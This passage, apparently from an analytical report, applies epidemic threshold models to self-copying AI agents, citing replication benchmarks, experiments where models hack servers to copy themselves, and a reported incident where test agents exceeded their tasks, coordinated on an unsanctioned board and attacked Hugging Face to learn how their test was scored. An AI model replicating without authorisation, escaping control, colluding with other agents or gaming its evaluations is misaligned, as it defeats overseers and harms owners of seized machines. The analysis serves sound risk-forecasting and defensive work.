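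The delay did not always occur. When the noise came from random births, infections and recoveries, reported infections shifted before the crossing in 70 per cent of the series, and Olajide and colleagues left those series out of the comparison. The simplest model also produces large chance clusters below the threshold, so some of these shifts may have been temporary. The variance was rising before the shift in 69 per cent of the remaining series, the lowest figure of the seven.

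Olajide and colleagues count a statistic that rises before R reaches 1 as a false positive, because cases have not yet visibly risen. In most of the studies described earlier, the same signal would count as a success. The results from Olajide and colleagues therefore support using variance to anticipate a visible rise in cases, but not to anticipate when R will cross 1.

An alarm raised while R is still below 1 is a forecast, whereas a later alarm detects a change that has already happened. The alarm alone often doesn't show whether R has passed 1. The algorithm in *Dynamical footprints enable detection of disease emergence*, for example, signals emergence when a weighted combination of statistics exceeds a fixed level, which can happen before or after the crossing. To know whether the alarm came in time to prevent the crossing, someone has to estimate when R passed 1.

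Dibble and colleagues hope to combine the two stages by estimating the sweep rate from critical slowing down and the importation rate from case data, then using their formula to predict the waiting time. This could work if measles returns gradually. But when R rises quickly, the statistics used to estimate the sweep rate lag behind it, and when R jumps in a single step, there is no sweep to measure beforehand.

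To prevent an outbreak, an agency acting on a forecast would have had to stop R from jumping from 0.6 to 1.5. An agency that instead detects the outbreak at 100 cases has to bring R back down. Even if it returns R to 0.6 immediately, the average count takes about 74 days to fall to 10, and people continue to catch the infection throughout that time.

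## A reproduction number for self-copying AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions on a computer. If an agent could obtain computing power and start copies of itself without authorisation, the population of copies would grow or die out much as an infection does. For such AI replicators, R is the average number of new running copies that one copy establishes before it stops running, usually because someone shuts it down. The threshold is again R = 1, above which the population can grow until suitable computers run short.

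The value of R depends on what counts as a copy. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models populations of self-copying agents mathematically and counts a new member only if it is active and can help to add others. Moving a model's files to another machine is not enough by itself. A copy that runs but can't make further copies is like a patient who catches an infection but can't pass it on.

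### The factors of R

R is the number of attempts a copy makes in its lifetime, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. A copy that makes one attempt every six hours and lasts 30 hours on average makes five attempts, so R exceeds 1 only if the success rate is above 20 per cent. If defenders find copies twice as fast, R halves, whatever the success rate.

For an attempt to succeed, the agent must obtain computing power, transfer the model to it, start the copy, and keep the copy running until it begins its own attempts. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of passing these four stages, provided that each is measured among attempts that passed the earlier stages. If a copy is lost after it begins its own attempts, the loss shortens its lifetime and is counted in the first factor.

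*Personality self-replicators*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, considers agents that could skip a stage of replication by calling a commercial AI model over the internet instead of transferring and running one themselves. This removes one source of failure, but the agents then depend on the model's provider, which could stop many copies at once by closing their accounts.

Crawley and Tanaka derive the same threshold slightly differently. In their simplest case, each agent makes one copying attempt per period, which succeeds with probability q and then adds κ agents on average, while a fraction μ of the population disappears. The population grows if κq is greater than μ, so R = κq/μ. With κ = 1 and μ = 0.2, an agent lasts five periods on average, and the population again grows only if the success rate is above 20 per cent.

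### Why steady progress can move R sharply

Each of the four stages involves smaller steps that can fail. Suppose an attempt requires 20 steps, and each succeeds independently with probability p. With five attempts per lifetime, R = 5p²⁰. R is then about 0.6 at p = 0.90, 1.8 at p = 0.95, and 4.1 at p = 0.99.

R passes 1 when p is about 0.923. Near that point, raising p by one per cent of its value raises R by about 22 per cent, because the improvement applies at each of the 20 steps. Reducing the failure rate per step from 10 to 5 per cent triples R. Someone tracking only the success rate per step would see modest progress while the population went from certain extinction to possible growth. Longer tasks make the change steeper and raise the threshold, which is at a p of about 0.96 for 40 steps.

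These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent. The next table compares them with two other cases. In one, the agent can retry each failed step once, and the second try is independent of the first. In the other, the steps either all succeed or all fail, for instance because success depends only on whether the target machine has any defences.

| Success per step | R, independent steps | R, one retry per step | R, steps succeed or fail together |
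|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.06 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.6 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| 0.95 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.99 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Both changes raise R and make it less sensitive to further progress over this range. With retries, R rises steeply at lower success rates, so an agent that succeeds at only 80 per cent of steps is already past the threshold. The table overstates the benefit of retries, because they take time and may attract attention, and an agent that failed because it misunderstood something will often fail again in the same way.

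The effect is different when the agents share a bottleneck. If 19 steps each succeed 99 per cent of the time and the last succeeds only 15 per cent of the time, R is again about 0.6. Perfecting the 19 easy steps would raise R only to 0.75, but raising the hard step's success rate to 50 per cent would raise it to about 2.1. The time at which R crosses 1 then depends on a single skill, so average performance over the 20 steps is a poor predictor of it.

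The outcomes of a copy's attempts can also be linked. At p = 0.95, R is 1.8 whether a copy's five attempts are independent or all succeed or fail together. But a line started by one copy dies out about 17 per cent of the time if the attempts are independent, and 70 per cent if they succeed or fail together. In the linked case, most copies leave no successors, as with superspreading in an epidemic.

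### Measured success rates

All the success rates published so far come from controlled settings. The longest record is for RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations that the UK government's AI Security Institute built to measure the skills that replication requires. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of these evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

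An average success rate of 60 per cent cannot go straight into the formula for R. If the 11 tasks were consecutive steps, each with a 60 per cent success rate, only about one attempt in 275 would succeed. If models nearly always completed some of the tasks and nearly always failed others, hardly any attempts would succeed. The actual results are closer to the second case, since models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at replicating onto the computers and keeping their access. The UK AI Security Institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete the whole sequence undetected. It added that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate, or that it would try to without instructions.

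Researchers at Fudan University had already claimed self-replication in 2024, and a follow-up by Pan and colleagues in 2025 reported a 70 per cent success rate with Qwen2.5-32B, a model anyone can download. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, point out that this agent had direct access to the target machine from the start. In terms of R, the experimenters had set the chance of obtaining computing power to 100 per cent. The Fudan result was therefore evidence about transferring and starting a model, but it didn't show whether an agent could gain access to a machine that nobody had given it.

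Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, closed part of that gap in May 2026. Their agents had to break into a prepared server, copy a model and its supporting software to it, and get the copy to answer requests. The next table gives the results for models that copied themselves. The last two columns show one divided by the success rate, which is the number of attempts a copy would need in its lifetime to reach R = 1 if every target were this easy.

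| Model and target | Runs without a refusal | Working copy | Attempts needed for R = 1 | Attempts needed, counting refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 33% | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 13% | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, first server | 47 | 19% | 5 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, second server | 114 | 9% | 11 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, third server | 94 | 6% | 16 | 70 |

Refusals make a large difference on the third server, where the model refused the task in 78 per cent of runs. The lower rates on the later servers may not mean the copies were worse than the original, because each server had a different weakness. Air and colleagues also counted a copy as working once it answered requests, whether or not it could make another copy, so these rates are too high for a strict calculation of R.

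Air and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 install a copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B rather than copy themselves, because the developers of the commercial models keep the model files private. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of runs without a refusal. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33 per cent, the same as the best Qwen model, and older Claude and GPT models in 16 per cent or less. In five attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 would install about four copies on average, but each would be a Qwen agent with Qwen's lower success rate. Whether the number of copies kept growing would therefore depend on Qwen's R.

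The results by stage show a bottleneck of the kind described above. Claude Opus 4.5, released three months before Opus 4.6, gained full access to the server in every run where it did not refuse. It started the copied model in 70 per cent of those runs, but got it to respond in only 16 per cent. Its success rate at that final stage was 23 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.5 had matched Opus 4.6 at that stage alone, its overall success rate would have risen from 16 to 60 per cent, so most of the improvement between the two models came from that stage.

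### What the tests leave out

Air and colleagues also ran a chain of copies across four machines on three continents. After a single instruction to the first agent, three successive copies appeared in 2 hours and 41 minutes, before the researchers stopped the experiment. This shows that a copy can make another copy, but it provides little information about R. Each machine had exactly one prepared target, so no copy could have produced more than one successor, and R could not have exceeded 1.

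No defender tried to remove those copies, and how long a copy survives may matter as much as how skilled it is. Air and colleagues put the time for one replication at 30 to 60 minutes and cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. A copy that lasted ten days and made one attempt an hour would have 240 attempts, so a success rate of about 0.4 per cent would give R = 1. If it lasted only three hours, it would need a success rate of 33 per cent. Ten days is probably too long for a replicator, since a large model running on someone else's expensive hardware is easier to notice than an intruder quietly reading files.

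The 240 attempts would also need 240 suitable targets. The prompts in these experiments named the target server, which had one easy weakness and no defensive software. Few internet-facing servers have the hardware to run such a model, and Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding ones that an agent can reach and exploit. If a copy found only one suitable server in its lifetime, a 33 per cent success rate would give an R of 0.33.

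*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes a scenario in which an automated process periodically scales down the services an agent has deployed, simulating a persistent threat of termination. A test like this could measure both copying attempts and losses to removal, which are needed to estimate R, if it also tracked the copies that each copy makes.

Agents that bought or rented computers would not need to break into them. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, considers this route and is partly reproduced by Longterm Wiki. It defines rogue agents as ones that no person or organisation controls, and argues that they could make enough money from fraud to expand and could acquire hardware despite having no legal standing. METR found no decisive barrier to their multiplying to the equivalent of thousands or millions of human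 workers. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, though, METR's researchers disagreed about how likely agents with only the minimum skills were to reach a dangerous scale.

METR's argument is more about the later part of an outbreak than its beginning. METR gives reasons to think that agents would not run short of computers or money soon after R passes 1, but doesn't estimate whether one agent would replace itself before losing its accounts or hardware. The argument also relies on reasoning about markets and policing, and includes no experiment in which agents had to pay their own running costs.

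A brief search in October 2026 found no published estimate of R for AI agents that copy themselves. Crawley and Tanaka give a formula and illustrative numbers but state that their model does not establish whether present populations are near the threshold. The closest measurement is in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which reports a reproduction number for a harmful influence passing between AI agents in a simulation. R fell below 1 as the pool of uninfected agents shrank, and a few agents did most of the spreading. But this R measures how many existing agents one infected agent affects, not how many new agents it starts.

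### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing went beyond their assigned tasks and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of agents acted without authorisation for days. The evidence suggests that their number grew for some reason other than self-copying, although the growth might look like replication.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, describes how the number of agents involved rose. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. Roughly 700 joined the attack, which seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was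 scored. Many more agents joined the board after OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July, and activity declined after many runs ended on 12 July.

In epidemic terms, OpenAI's launches were importations. A high importation rate can sustain a large population even when R is zero, and that population disappears when the importations stop. The count of 700 attackers is therefore not evidence that R was close to 1. Estimating R would require records of which agents started which others, and whether the new agents kept running outside OpenAI's control.

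Crawley and Tanaka use a broader definition that counts recruiting an existing AI system as an addition to a population, and they cite this incident as an example. By that definition something did spread, because agents that found the board recruited others to a joint project. But they could recruit only agents that OpenAI had launched, and the recruits stopped when their runs ended. Recruitment could have a reproduction number above 1 for a few days while no agent copied itself.

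### Where the comparison with disease breaks down

If copies act independently, the birth–death–immigration process carries over with little change. The importation rate becomes the rate at which new replicators escape or are released, and the removal rate becomes the rate at which copies end. The formulas for the mean, variance and relaxation time stay the same. If copies last 30 hours on average, the relaxation time at R = 0.9 is 12.5 days, compared with 100 days for the ten-day infection in the earlier examples.

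Differences between hosts affect R for both infections and self-copying agents. People with many contacts tend to catch an infection early, and replicators would probably take the worst-defended servers first, so R would fall as these hosts ran out. A computer's hardware also limits which models it can run. An agent on a powerful machine might be able to install only a smaller model on the next one, and its successors would then be less capable.

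Defenders can also use a software update to remove the same weakness from thousands of servers within days, whereas a vaccination campaign has to reach people one by one. A larger population of agents should also be easier to detect, so each copy would survive for less time as the population grew. Crawley and Tanaka's main model omits this effect because it holds the fraction of copies lost per period constant, although they note that this fraction could vary with population size.

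#### Cooperation between copies

Cooperation is the most serious departure from the disease model. In the simplest model of an infection, one case does not make another more infectious. AI agents can divide work and share what they find, so R can depend on how many copies are running. METR concluded that the agents on the message board reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

Crawley and Tanaka illustrate this with 16 agents that cooperate on each attempt and succeed 10 per cent of the time. They would need to succeed 20 per cent of the time to balance their losses, so R is 0.5. Crawley and Tanaka assume that each doubling of the population removes a fixed share of the remaining failures, about 2.4 per cent in this example. R then reaches 1 at about 463 agents, even if no individual agent improves. The population shrinks if it is below this size and grows if it is above it,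 which ecologists call a strong Allee effect.

The threshold of 463 agents is very uncertain. Crawley and Tanaka fitted the benefit of cooperation to published results from a test of hacking skills with 1, 4 and 16 agents. In the same example, their lowest fitted value gives a threshold of about 1,800 agents, and their highest gives about 90. Each fit uses only three points, and the test did not involve replication. They also assume that a successful joint attempt adds agents in proportion to the existing population. In another version of the model, where crowding eventually makes cooperation less effective, the population grows between about 761 and 2,610 agents and shrinks outside that range.

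For independent copies, a large first release makes growth more likely when R is already above 1, but it cannot raise R above 1. If R is 0.6 and an operator starts 1,000 copies at once, they lead to about 2,500 copies in total, including the first 1,000, and then die out. If R is 1.2, the simplest model gives a single copy's line an 83 per cent chance of dying out, but the chance that the lines from 20 copies all die out is only about 3 per cent.

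When agents cooperate, R can depend on how many there are. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, R was 0.5 in tests on 16 agents, but an operator who released 1,000 of the same agents together would start with R above 1. No early warning signal could build up beforehand, because the population would already be above the threshold on its first day.

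## Could releases, scaffolding or compute outrun the warning?

When copies act independently, R rises only if they make more attempts, succeed more often or last longer. A new AI model, better scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and working loop) or a new supply of computers could each raise R. The number of running copies could give a statistical warning only if R rose gradually, or in small steps with enough time between them for the number to settle.

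### New models

A better model mainly raises the chance that an attempt at copying succeeds. Simulated attacks on company networks probably provide the most detailed public evidence of how much one release can change success on a long task. In The Last Ones, a test built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a model starts with access to a small, weakly defended network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and finished all 32 in 3 of its 10 attempts.

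The rise in the average looks modest, but the finishing rate went from zero to 30 per cent. Ten attempts per model are too few to be sure that the finishing rate really changed. If the three successes had fallen at random among the twenty attempts, all three would have belonged to the same model about one time in five. But AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a second simulated attack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that capability can jump between versions of one model, so a count of public releases would miss some of the jumps.

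A few hard steps late in the attack may also have stopped many attempts. If every step were equally hard and an attempt ended at the first failure, a model averaging 16 steps would finish about 22 per cent of its attempts, and one averaging 22 steps about 46 per cent. Both models finished less often than that. Progress on one of the hard steps could therefore raise the finishing rate a lot.

The contrast was sharper on Zero Energy, a harder test that simulates a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.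 Chance is a poor explanation for these results, since even eleven successes in a row would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 76 per cent.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the main conditions that favoured the attacker: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to protect. The fault was in the network itself, so GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same advantage. If so, these conditions made the test easier for all three models and do not explain why only two passed.

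The older model was not far behind on short tasks. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 100 per cent of individual network-attack tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol at 94 per cent. For finding and exploiting software flaws, the figures were 100 and 85 per cent. Small gaps on short tasks alongside a complete reversal on a long one match the earlier 20-step example, in which small gains at each step multiply. A model with an 85 per cent chance of success at each step would complete all 20 steps only 4 per cent of the time. The two tests used different tasks, though, so the match may be partly coincidence.

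Irregular also measured evasion, the ability to avoid detection, and found almost no change, from 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 52 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Because a copy that cannot avoid detection does not last long, the release may have raised the chance of success per attempt while leaving the lifetime of a copy roughly unchanged.

A release can also raise R by making attempts faster. A typical Zero Energy run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours, according to Zorz. If a copying attempt took as long as one of these runs, a copy that lasted two days would have time for about three attempts instead of one. R would nearly triple, but the success rate alone would not show the change because it would be 100 per cent both times.

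None of these models can copy itself without its own files, which the developers keep private. For replicators that run their own model, the important release is therefore a comparable open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI expects open-weight models may reach comparable cyber capabilities in 2027. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so the lag would be 4 to 16 months. This gives defenders time to prepare but does not make the step smaller, because people everywhere can use the files on the day they are published, and the developer cannot take them back.

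### Better scaffolding

Scaffolding can raise both the chance that an attempt succeeds and the number of attempts a copy has time to make. It is ordinary software, so an operator could rewrite it overnight without training anything, and every copy started afterwards could use the new version. R would then change in a step, within about one generation.

The clearest example of a sudden gain comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the same model on the same day. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's Standard harness (another word for scaffolding) and 99.9 per cent with a harness called the Provider Adapter, which also cost less to run. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves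 the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on work it has already done.

Longer reasoning made less difference than changing the harness. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to none, 34 points more than it scored on the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. Where both harnesses solved a game at the same reasoning setting, the Provider Adapter was about 3.7 times as fast. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect from July, when the company turned on two comparable settings for GPT-5.6 Sol.

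Changing the model still mattered more than changing the harness. On the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, about eight times as high.

These results show that performance on a puzzle benchmark can jump without new weights, but no one has tested whether the gain carries over to replication. If copying attempts became 3.7 times as fast and nothing else changed, R would rise from 0.3 to 1.1.

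There is more direct evidence for one stage of replication, setting up the software needed to run a model. In October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published experiments on models that set up copies of AI models on other machines. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* (roughly, "AI as a household virus") reports that a small model completed this stage in 45 per cent of attempts, and in 61 to 84 per cent when each generation passed notes to the next. If the other stages stayed the same, an R of 0.6 would rise to 0.8 at the lower figure and 1.1 at the higher one. The notes improved from one generation to the next, so this kind of gain might build up over several generations instead of in one step.

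Scaffolding is also a reason to distrust smooth trends in test results. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, using a simple scaffold and a low limit on how much text a model may process per task. It uses these restrictions to compare models fairly over time, and acknowledges that both lead it to understate what models can do. An operator who wanted copies to spread would have no reason to keep either restriction.

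### Newly available computers

R can stay low, however capable the model is, if few computers are both accessible to a copy of it and powerful enough to run it. One flaw shared by many machines, or one provider that rents to anyone, could end this shortage of computers for all copies at once.

If copies last two days and have an R of 0.3 because they can enter few machines, a newly discovered flaw that opens ten times as many machines raises R to 3. Ten copies would then become about 27 after one day and about 11,000 after a week, if suitable machines did not run out. If the owners fixed the flaw after one day and R returned to 0.3, the average number of copies would fall below one about nine days later. If they needed a week to fix it, this would take nearly four weeks after the repair. A quick repair limits the damage but gives no warning before R passes 1.

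#### The Slammer worm

A flaw shared by many computers can suddenly let a worm spread. In January 2003 the Slammer worm spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software, for which a patch had been available for about six months. David Moore, Vern Paxson and colleagues found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds, and that the worm reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It infected at least 75,000 machines.

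At Slammer's early rate of spread, an infected machine left running for an hour would have infected nearly 300 others. To keep R below 1, defenders would have had to disconnect each infected machine after about 12 seconds on average. Slammer had no subcritical period to study, because no copies existed before its release.

An AI replicator could not spread as fast as Slammer because it would have to copy far more data. Slammer was a few hundred bytes long, whereas the files of GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, take up more than a terabyte. Slower spread gives defenders more time after R passes 1, but R can still pass 1 just as abruptly, because it measures how many successors a copy leaves, not how quickly.

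#### Household devices

In its experiments, Anthropic looked at cheap devices as possible hosts. Criminals already use many such devices. In the 2016 Mirai attacks, they took over home routers and cameras. More recently, a network called Kimwolf exploited unbranded television boxes, some of which shipped with an open maintenance port.

So far, the models that fit on these devices cannot complete the copying sequence. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes a trial on eight simulated Android machines with a deliberately open port. GLM-5.2 completed the sequence on all eight machines in four of five trials and on seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on the devices. No other open-weight model in the trial could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. Anthropic also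 spread a mid-sized model across 15 real television boxes, which together produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. At that rate, writing 100,000 tokens takes about three days.

This gap could close suddenly if a developer released a model that was both small and capable enough, because a very large number of devices would become possible hosts on the same day. Michael Bailey, who studies worms and botnets at Georgia Tech, is more cautious. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, he points out that the network was simulated and trivial to break into, and that Mirai's creators had to do extra work for each new type of device. That variety breaks one large jump in possible hosts into several smaller ones. AI could do the extra work instead, but Bailey does not think Anthropic demonstrated this convincingly.

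Even a large network of such devices would have little computing power. Anthropic estimates that a network the size of Kimwolf could hold about 133,000 copies, but would have at most the computing power of about 40 high-end AI chips.

#### Rented computers

An agent that rents computers may have to prove its identity to the provider. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues found in 2025 that models navigated providers' websites well in AISI's RepliBench tests but struggled with identity checks. Models have improved greatly since then, so this result may no longer hold.

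If identity checks stop 19 of every 20 attempts to open an account, a single provider without them would make success at that stage 20 times as likely for every copy that could pay. Once that provider understood what the accounts were for, it could close them all within an hour. Rented computers might therefore allow R to rise suddenly and fall just as suddenly.

### The time between steps

Whether seven weeks between releases is long depends on how long a copy lasts. If a copy lasted two days on average, seven weeks would be about 25 lifetimes. The two-day figure is hypothetical, because nobody has measured how long an AI replicator would survive against real defenders.

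The next table compares this invented lifetime with two others. In the table, the number of copies counts as settled after three relaxation times, when about 5 per cent of a disturbance remains.

| Average lifetime of a copy | Lifetimes in seven weeks | Relaxation time at R = 0.5 | Relaxation time at R = 0.8 | Counts settle between releases if R is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 196 | 12 hours | 30 hours | 0.98 |
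| 2 days | 25 | 4 days | 10 days | 0.88 |
| 14 days | 3.5 | 28 days | 70 days | 0.14 |

If copies lasted two days, their number would settle before the next release in most cases, and the main danger would be how far each release raised R. The timing of releases could matter more for replicators on household devices. Centrum.cz reports that setting up a copy on cheap hardware took a smaller model 28 to 51 hours and a larger one 71 to 150 hours. A copy there would need to last more than a day to leave any successors, or about three days or more with the larger model. If copies lasted two weeks and R was near the threshold, the next release would arrive long before their number had settled.

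AISI's measurements allow a rough guess at the size of a step in R. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace the length grows by about 27 per cent in seven weeks. The next table converts this growth into R for copies that make five attempts at a 20-step task, assuming that the failure rate per step roughly halves each time the task length doubles. The table is an illustration, not a forecast, because no one has shown that skill at copying follows this trend.

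| Release, seven weeks apart | Success per step | R | Rise in R from the previous release | Rise needed to reach R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 86.4% | 0.27 | – | 270% |
| Second | 89.1% | 0.50 | 85% | 100% |
| Third | 91.3% | 0.81 | 63% | 23% |
| Fourth | 93.1% | 1.19 | 47% | – |

In this example R rises in steps and crosses the threshold on the fourth release. With two-day copies and a steady trickle of escapes, an analyst would have some chance of anticipating the crossing, because the settled variance is about seven times as high at the third release as at the second. An estimate from all seven weeks of data would typically be wrong by about two-thirds, but a sevenfold rise might still be noticeable.

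A larger step would remove that chance. If one release doubled the task length instead of raising it by 27 per cent, R would jump straight from 0.27 to 1.16. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded the trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster one.

### No baseline to compare with

The calculation above depends on occasional escapes, and there is little sign of any. Anthropic has not publicly demonstrated a replicator spreading among real consumer devices, and the other copying results come from prepared machines. Epidemiologists tracking measles have decades of weekly reports from before a resurgence, but there is no comparable series for AI replicators.

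Suppose that a replicator escapes once a year on average and copies last two days. Even at R = 0.8, about 99 per cent of the time there would be no copy running, and 87 per cent of seven-week periods would pass without an escape. A series of zeros has no variance, and its autocorrelation is undefined. The same zeros would appear at R = 0.3, so nobody could tell from the record how close R was to the threshold.

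An escape would be easy to miss. At R = 0.8, it would lead to five copies on average, including the first, before the line died out. If the owners of the affected computers took the copies for ordinary intrusions and deleted them, nobody would record that one copy had started another.

### A gradual rise or a sudden jump

Releases, scaffolding and compute all change at particular moments, so R seems more likely to rise in steps than smoothly. The disagreement is about whether the steps would be small enough for R to spend some time just below 1.

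AISI's trend is some evidence for small steps. Leaving out any one model changes the doubling time by only a few weeks, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI calculates a similar 4.2 months from METR's tests of software tasks. However, the regular trend comes from the models that the tests could still measure, and the tests can no longer show how large the latest steps are. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 nearly did.

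Partial failures also suggest that R will rise more slowly, because one weak skill can keep it low while the others improve. GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at breaking in but no better at hiding, and Irregular found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. But a release that improves the weakest skill can raise R by a large factor in a single step.

Developers can reduce the effect of a release by limiting who may use a model and for what. In tests designed to get round its safeguards, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden hacking help, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts rated as risky. For agents that call a commercial model over the internet, the share of such requests that succeed would have fallen by about four-fifths, even as the model became more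 capable. But all of those agents would face the same safeguard, so if someone found a reliable way round it, requests would succeed up to 12 times as often for everyone who learned the method. An open-weight model offers even less protection, since users can remove its safeguards.

Defenders would also respond, but at different times in different organisations, which would spread out the effect of any single change. After the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to repair flaws within hours and disconnect systems that do not need to be on the internet. Both measures reduce the number of available hosts, while faster detection shortens the life of each copy. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the centre's Peter Haigh cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably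 break into any well-defended organisation. He also acknowledged that none of his advice was new, so organisations that ignored it before may do so again.

The main evidence for a jump is that one model never succeeded on Zero Energy and its successor always did. AISI studies these capabilities full time and was still surprised. It had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time it was used. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that progress in 2026 outran AISI's forecasts even though AISI kept revising them upwards. But forecasters can miss a steady acceleration as well as a jump, so the surprise alone does not show which happened. The Zero Energy results also do not show how a model of intermediate ability would have done.

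The channels can also combine. If a new model, better scaffolding and a newly opened group of machines each raised R by 50 per cent in the same month, R would rise more than threefold, from 0.3 to just above 1, for example. These increases are more likely to coincide than if they were independent, because developers often improve scaffolding alongside their models, and a model that finds new flaws makes more machines available. On Zero Energy, the two Astra models found ways in that AISI had not planted.

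Safer behaviour could hide part of a rise in R. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. If that result carried over to real use, fewer agents would escape, so the importation rate would fall while the agents that did escape became more capable. Suppose the rate fell to a fifth while R rose from 0.5 to 0.9. The average number of running copies would stay the same. The variance would be five times as high, but with so few copies an analyst would have very little data to estimate it from.

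## Warnings that do not rely on slow change

When R jumps, the case counts before the jump contain no warning. An agency can instead estimate how far R is from 1 and compare that distance with the changes it expects. It can also monitor whatever drives R, or make a large change in smaller steps. Researchers have also proposed newer statistics, some of which should respond faster than variance or autocorrelation.

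### Measuring the distance to the threshold

An infection with a steady R of 0.9 produces no trend, yet a rise of about 11 per cent in R would start an epidemic. *Estimating the distance to an epidemic threshold* (O'Dea, Park and Drake, 2018) describes a way to detect how close an infection is to that threshold from a single stretch of data. The distance is the rate at which disturbances shrink, which is γ(1−R) in the simplest model.

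The analyst calculates the autocorrelation at many lags and fits two curves to it, one that decays smoothly and one that oscillates as it decays. The decay rate of the better-fitting curve gives the distance. If neither curve fits well enough, the method gives no estimate. Converting the distance into R also requires γ, so the analyst has to know how long infections last.

O'Dea and colleagues tested the method on a simulated 22-day infection in a city of 10 million, using 1,040 weekly observations (20 years). Below the threshold, estimates from the number of infected people were good, but estimates from the number of susceptible people were not, because births and deaths restore that number slowly whatever the value of R.

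The record has to be much longer than the relaxation time, and the gap between observations much shorter. At R₀ = 0.9, the relaxation time was about 23 weeks, and observations more than four weeks apart gave no estimates. With poor reporting, fewer series gave an estimate, but the remaining estimates were not clearly less accurate, and a missing estimate is better for an agency than a wrong one.

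Few agencies have 20 years of data from a period when R was steady. The next table gives rough errors for shorter records of the same infection. For a record of length T, the typical error in R is about √(2(1−R)/(γT)). Short records also make R look too low, by about 4/(γT) on average, because the average calculated from a short record partly follows the fluctuations, which makes them seem to fade sooner.

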